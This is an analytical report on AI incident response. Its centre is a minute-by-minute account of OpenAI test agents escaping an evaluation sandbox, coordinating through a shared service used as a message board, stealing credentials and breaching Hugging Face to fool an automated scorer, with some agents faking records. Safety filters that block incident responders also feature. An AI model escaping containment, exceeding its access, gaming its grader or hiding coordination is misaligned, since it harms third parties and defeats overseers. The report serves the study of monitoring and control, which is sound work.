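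These conditions are too vague for another developer to know what would lead to a shutdown or how to end one. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Rep. Liccardo's office told Lutnick on 18 June that the order appeared to be a significant new use of a 2018 export control law and raised important questions for the wider AI industry.

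Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. A shared scale would give governments and developers a clearer basis for withdrawing and restoring a model. One weakness is that Anthropic plans to begin emergency measures for the worst jailbreaks only after confirming their severity. If somebody may already be using one against a power grid, the expected harm could justify acting sooner.

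Reducing false alarms could wait until after the return to service, since users whose requests were blocked still got an answer from the older model. In August, Anthropic updated Fable 5's separate biology safeguards to reduce false alarms. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

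### What organisations do after real incidents

Fable 5's return is unusually well documented. For a broader view, Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents and used one news article for each. They had a language model, GPT-5-mini, extract every action that followed the incident, and it found at least one action in 6,902 of the articles. The model then gave each incident up to five labels from a list of 32 kinds of response. The team took 23 of these from a list by MIT researchers and added nine after examining responses to real incidents.

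The table shows the range across the three databases. The percentages are of the incidents the model classified, and one incident can appear in several rows.

| Reported response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Reporting of the incident | 29–42% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 20–25% |
| Financial or market measures, including compensation | 13–16% |
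| Training and support, including help for victims | 11–17% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

Investigation was the most common kind of response in all three databases. Help for victims is probably rarer than it appears in the table, because the support row also includes staff training and media literacy, and the financial row also includes bans on selling a product.

The labels seem fairly reliable. Two people independently labelled 300 of the incidents, and the model agreed with each of them more closely than they agreed with each other. In a separate check of 375 extracted actions, 87% matched the original articles.

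The study's reliance on news coverage is a bigger problem than its labelling. Lawsuits make the news, but a developer may retrain a model without telling anyone, so the study cannot show how often developers repair their models. Denial is probably undercounted too, because silence is rarely reported. For one of the databases, the study used only the first report of each incident, which tends to miss later steps such as compensation that may have come months afterwards. The study also counts promises as well as completed actions, and does not measure whether either reduced harm.

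### Help for people already harmed

Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which was against the airline's policy. He paid full price for his flights. Popchanovska and colleagues recount that the airline admitted the chatbot had been misleading and said it would update it, but did not give him the refund. The update might have protected later customers, but it did not compensate him. A tribunal in British Columbia later ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was legally separate from the company and responsible for itself.

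Some harms need remedies other than money. ChatGPT falsely stated that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for it. ChatGPT later began searching current news when asked about people, which may prevent similar errors, but anyone who had read the earlier answer could still believe it. The man took his complaint to Norway's data protection authority. A useful remedy would include a correction that reaches the people who read the false answer, if anyone can identify them.

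Developers should therefore plan help for victims separately from the repair and give it its own staff and budget. Someone has to find the people affected, tell them what happened, and offer what they need, such as a corrected medical record, a refund or counselling. In the earlier example of a chatbot that made users dependent, 80% of the harm came after the fix, and the engineers who repaired the model could have done little about it.

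Some of this help is as urgent as containment. A parent who gave a child too much medicine on a chatbot's advice needs to hear from a doctor that day, even if the company takes another month to agree on compensation. The company should keep the original conversation, with suitable privacy protection, because the parent may need it to prove what the chatbot recommended.

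## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, link by link

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the agents' full capabilities. The public timeline is unusually exact, often to the minute, so we can ask at each gap between events what a faster response could still have changed.

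The evaluation was ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline, but the agents shared one internal service for installing software and used it as a message board. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, played a smaller part.

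The times below are in UTC and come mainly from OpenAI's 26 August technical report. The last column measures time from when confidential data first leaked from Hugging Face's production systems.

| Time | Event | Distance from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents reach the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices at around this time | 45 days before |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but the evaluation continues | 14 days before |
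| 5 July, 19:50 | Responders open a security incident | 5 days before |
| 6 July, 01:16 | The rebuilt service comes online | 5 days before |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume | 3–4 days before |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents have outside access again | 3 days before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents breach Hugging Face | – |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off | 2 days after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, source unknown | 5 days after |
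| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's security tool raises another alert | 8 days after |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs | 8 days after |
| 20 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face | 9 days after |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 10 days after |
| 23 July | Staff report the model weights locked | 12 days after |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more copy | 18 days after |

### The signs in May and June

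Recognition was the first link to fail. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access, but no incident response followed. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run had used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to write to the company's platform. OpenAI has found no connection between that activity and the July attack, but an investigation in May might have uncovered the activity and given Hugging Face a warning six weeks before the breach.

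At that point every later step could still have worked. Responders had 45 days to stop the runs, close the route to the internet and warn others. Nobody outside OpenAI could make up for the missed recognition, because only OpenAI could see into its training runs.

During the delay, agents running on the research model were also learning the habits that led to the attack. They trained in the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as the run went on, and that training had rewarded some of this behavior.

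A second chance came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the software service as a message board and as a route into the network. The diagnosis was good, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before, and responders did not discover this until 5 July.

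Under the rule for containing before confirming, stopping the test would have been an easy choice, because a pause does so little harm. OpenAI has not explained the advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the technical report contains essentially none of the OpenAI employees' reasoning. The staff may have thought such behaviour was normal in a hacking test, or doubted that they had the authority to end one. Better training would help with the first problem, but not much with the second.

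Responders opened a security incident only after the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service late on 4 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling it did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. One team had seen the board in May and the on-call staff had identified it in June, but the company failed both times to get the information to those leaders.

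Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, say OpenAI missed multiple chances to spot the activity. OpenAI largely concedes this in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), where it acknowledges weaknesses in escalation and says some early signals should have triggered a response sooner.

### A repair that lasted two days

Responders worked quickly once they opened the incident. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running less than five and a half hours later. They blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator control, and on 6 July they reported it to the software's developer, which could then protect other customers. The rebuild happened to erase the message board.

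This was a reasonable repair for a damaged service, but it didn't address why the agents kept attacking it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some tasks may be impossible. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat. After the incident, OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. When evaluations resumed on 7 July, agents received the same kind of task and could reach the rebuilt service.

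The agents regained outside access at 00:06 on 8 July, 46 hours and 50 minutes after the rebuild. The rebuild had been under test for much less time than that. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the start of the earliest runs it examined at around 21:00 on 7 July, about three hours before the agents regained access. By late afternoon on 8 July, they also had a new message board.

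OpenAI's timeline contains one sign that the repair had worked. At 12:56 on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the service failed. It is unclear whether staff made these attempts as a test. If they did, three failures were weak evidence, because an agent that finds one route closed will look for another. A better test would have been to give a few closely watched agents some of the hardest tasks and see what they tried. Instead, according to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in large experiments.

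The agents then had more than 76 hours of outside access before they breached Hugging Face, so an alarm on 8, 9 or 10 July could still have prevented the breach. OpenAI already had monitors that checked a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it used them only on many training runs and not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI has used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this behaviour.

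### What Hugging Face supplied

The breach began on a Saturday. The agents had administrative access to several of Hugging Face's computer clusters less than 13 hours after first running commands on one of its machines. They eventually ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) judges that the breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited.

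OpenAI did not know about the attack, so Hugging Face had to detect and contain it without OpenAI's help. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the entry points, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also warned Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were using one of its customers' accounts as a base. Warning Modal would normally be the job of the attacking model's developer, but OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week later.

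One organisation's defences held after another's had failed, so in this respect the response was more like the chainmail that resuscitation researchers have proposed than a chain. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems and could not stop the agents at the source. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents turned to OpenAI's internal network.

Hugging Face was not especially fast either, with about two days between the breach and the cut-off. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

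Luck may have limited the size of the intrusion as much as Hugging Face's response did. METR found that a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July, and that all 11 agents it identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. METR thinks some external process probably killed them, but does not know what it was, and OpenAI's list of key events has no entry for it. Activity had therefore fallen sharply before Hugging Face ended the intrusion by cutting off the remaining agents.

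Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police without knowing where it came from. Its public post on 16 July was also its only way to warn a developer it could not identify. OpenAI saw the news and contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. At that point, neither company knew that OpenAI was responsible.

Hugging Face's investigation eventually found the network name of OpenAI's software service, though OpenAI doesn't say when. If Hugging Face already had the name on 17 July, comparing evidence could have revealed the source three days sooner, before the agents took over more of OpenAI's network on 19 July. Either way, OpenAI was running thousands of hacking agents, so it had good reason to check its own tests when it read about an attack by unidentified AI agents.

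### Analysing the attack logs

To work out what the attackers had touched, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the final count as 17,600 over four and a half days. Staff first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

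Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own computers. It reconstructed the attack in hours, and Hugging Face estimates that the work would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost to the blocked requests.

A company without spare computing power or staff who know open-weight models might have lost much more. Until responders know which credentials an attacker has taken, they cannot be sure they have replaced them all. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model before they need one.

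METR later ran into the same problem when filters on GPT-5.6 Sol interfered with its analysis. OpenAI then gave METR a version without the filters, which METR calls crucial to the work. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme for trusted security users, but only after it had contained the attack. Hugging Face does not ask developers to remove the filters for everyone, which would also help attackers. Developers could instead approve security teams in advance and give them a contact who can lift a block at any hour.

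### Five and a half hours on 19 July

OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, which was 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where the company has its headquarters. It concerned unusual activity by accounts connected with the software service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, after 5 hours and 34 minutes. The agents made these gains in between:

| Time | Since the alert | What the agents gained |
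|---|---|---|
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud |
| Soon after 16:35 | About 4 h 35 min | A copy of a machine's disk |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | A new administrator account on the software service |
| 16:50 | 4 h 47 min | Control of a session in the live test environment |
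| 17:00 | 4 h 57 min | Control of test connections that other agents were using |
| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | The answer to an assigned test task |

During the same run, agents also gained administrator access to a whole cluster and created public connections that may have exposed part of the internal system to the internet. OpenAI does not say when these events happened.

Six of the seven gains in the table came in the last 98 minutes. If responders had stopped the runs two hours sooner, the agents would have got only the secrets, and stopping the runs within two and a half hours of the alert would have prevented all seven gains. The secrets were perhaps the most serious loss, because each could give access to another system and responders cannot take back what an agent has read.

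OpenAI doesn't explain how its responders spent the time. Nothing yet connected the alert to Hugging Face, and someone had to work out which of many research jobs had caused it. But this was the third alarm in 22 days to involve agents and the same service, and responders did not need to know about Hugging Face to pause a test.

Containment required more than stopping the runs. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. The account created at 16:48 remained until 00:55, more than seven hours after responders began stopping the runs. Responders also cut most of the research environment's outside connections that day. They stopped tasks first, removed access next and locked the weights last, which broadly matches the order proposed earlier for agents.

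Withdrawing only the main research model would not have been enough. Some agents active on 19 July ran on a different internal model, related to OpenAI's forthcoming Astra. They regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had stolen and left behind. OpenAI had not noticed the theft on 13 July, so nobody had cleaned up after it.

The delay made containment more disruptive. On 27 June staff could have stopped one evaluation. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the whole container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. C, the loss from interruption in the decision rule, grew with the delay from part of one test to weeks of the company's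 main work.

### Notice, disclosure and the last copy

On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced, and learned that it had already replaced two. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this was how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. Hugging Face had already detected and contained the incident, and now it helped OpenAI recognise what its alert meant.

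The notice came a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, too late to stop the intrusion. It could still identify the attacker and help the company check for any stolen credentials it had missed.

Some other victims may have first learned of the intrusion from OpenAI's warning. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had also entered four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one to relay traffic and another to store data. OpenAI says it notifies the services directly but gives no dates, so the harm from any delay is unknown.

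OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, one day after making the connection. The quick disclosure helped at least one other developer, since it prompted the search in which Anthropic found its own break-ins. OpenAI's first account called the research model "pre-release", and a week later the company clarified that it had never planned to release the model. Publishing early and correcting this detail afterwards did more good than waiting for the full report in late August would have.

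By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked the weights. OpenAI also says that it stopped all training and use of the main research model, and of models derived from it, on 25 July. If the earlier shutdown was complete, it is unclear what remained to stop. On 28 July OpenAI told the public that it had deactivated the research model, and on 29 July it shut down another, little-used copy from the same family.

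There is no evidence that this copy did any harm. By 23 July the evaluation was blocked and the network restricted, so a forgotten copy was much less dangerous than it would have been a week earlier. But a shutdown order reaches only the copies that someone has listed. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and keeping a list up to date would be easier than compiling one during an emergency.

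Help for the victim was still under discussion by then. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that on 25 July Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences. OpenAI's August report provided much of the detail he had asked for but does not mention the request for computing resources.

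### Testing OpenAI's account

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the attack. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's timeline of the attack puts the discovery of usable Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 on 10 July, the first leak of confidential data at 04:38 on 11 July, and the first command run on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07 that afternoon. METR reconstructed the times from the transcripts, and its results agree with OpenAI's to within a few minutes. OpenAI supplied the data, however, so the two timelines are not fully independent.

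METR also found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI's first disclosure had described them as intent on finding test solutions. Many could already produce the right answer but believed the scorer would reject it unless they had reached it by the intended method. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the agents attacked Hugging Face for information they did not need.

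In its August post, OpenAI quotes several agents that declined to join the attack on ethical grounds. But METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Developers should therefore not count on agents to restrain one another while people work out what is happening.

METR's evidence also has limits. Its team of three had far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had faked, although the fakes METR found were small tests. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions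 except where noted.

METR's scope is the larger problem for assessing timing. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. It excluded the May sighting, the hours after the alert on 19 July and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI is therefore the only source for most of the failures of recognition and repair. Its account is fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent a warning that it ignored, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked whether there were other warnings.

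### New rules for escalation and stopping

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. This confusion probably contributed to the missed signs, since a security team may see agents passing notes as a model quirk, and researchers may see forbidden internet access as a security matter.

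OpenAI is therefore adding rules for misalignment to its incident response plan. The rules will define which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Under these rules, the team that saw both in May would have had to report them. The plan will also name the teams that must take part in a response.

OpenAI now monitors models' reasoning in all reinforcement learning training and in all evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

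The pause rule is the most important of these changes. An alarm now stops a run unless somebody can show that the alarm is false, whereas on 27 June a run continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. If the same limits had applied on 19 July, the run would have been paused by 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

But as OpenAI describes it, the 30-minute rule applies to alerts from the system that monitors models' reasoning. The alerts on 27 June and 19 July came from a conventional security tool. Unless the rule covers that tool too, a similar alert could still go unanswered for hours. OpenAI is also working on software that would stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, which could have helped early on a Sunday morning.

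If the monitors often stop expensive training runs over false alarms, researchers will press for looser limits, and the rule may not survive in practice. OpenAI has published neither the monitors' false-alarm rate nor the number of pauses since August.

The plan will also clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems, coordinate warnings to affected parties and approve a restart. Clarifying who approves a restart addresses the mistake of 7 July, when evaluations resumed before anyone in charge understood what the agents had been doing. OpenAI has not said publicly who will hold each of these powers or what evidence a restart will require. At a minimum, the person approving a restart could ask every team whether it has seen related behaviour. Asking this in July might have revealed the sighting from May.

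### One case judged in hindsight

The important signs are easier to pick out in hindsight. In May the team saw agents in a large research operation behave oddly, and OpenAI has not said how many equally odd observations came to nothing. If there were hundreds, missing this one is more understandable, and escalating them all would have taken a lot of work. The advice on 27 June is harder to excuse, because responders had already worked out what the agents were doing.

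Acting in May might not have prevented the breach. Responders made a narrow repair on 5 July, and the agents were back on the internet in two days. A similar repair in May might have failed just as quickly. Recognizing the problem earlier would have given OpenAI more time and more attempts to fix it, but OpenAI would still have had to understand why the agents kept looking for a way out.

The incident is also an unusual sample. It became public because it was severe and the victim published first. If another developer saw the same early signs and stopped its test that afternoon, it probably wrote no report, so there is nothing to compare OpenAI's response with.

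Hugging Face was also an unusual victim because it had an AI system sorting its security alerts, staff who could rebuild several clusters in days, and the hardware to run its own large model. A hospital or a small company might have taken weeks to notice the same agents, and OpenAI would then have had no replaced credentials from which to learn whom its agents had attacked.
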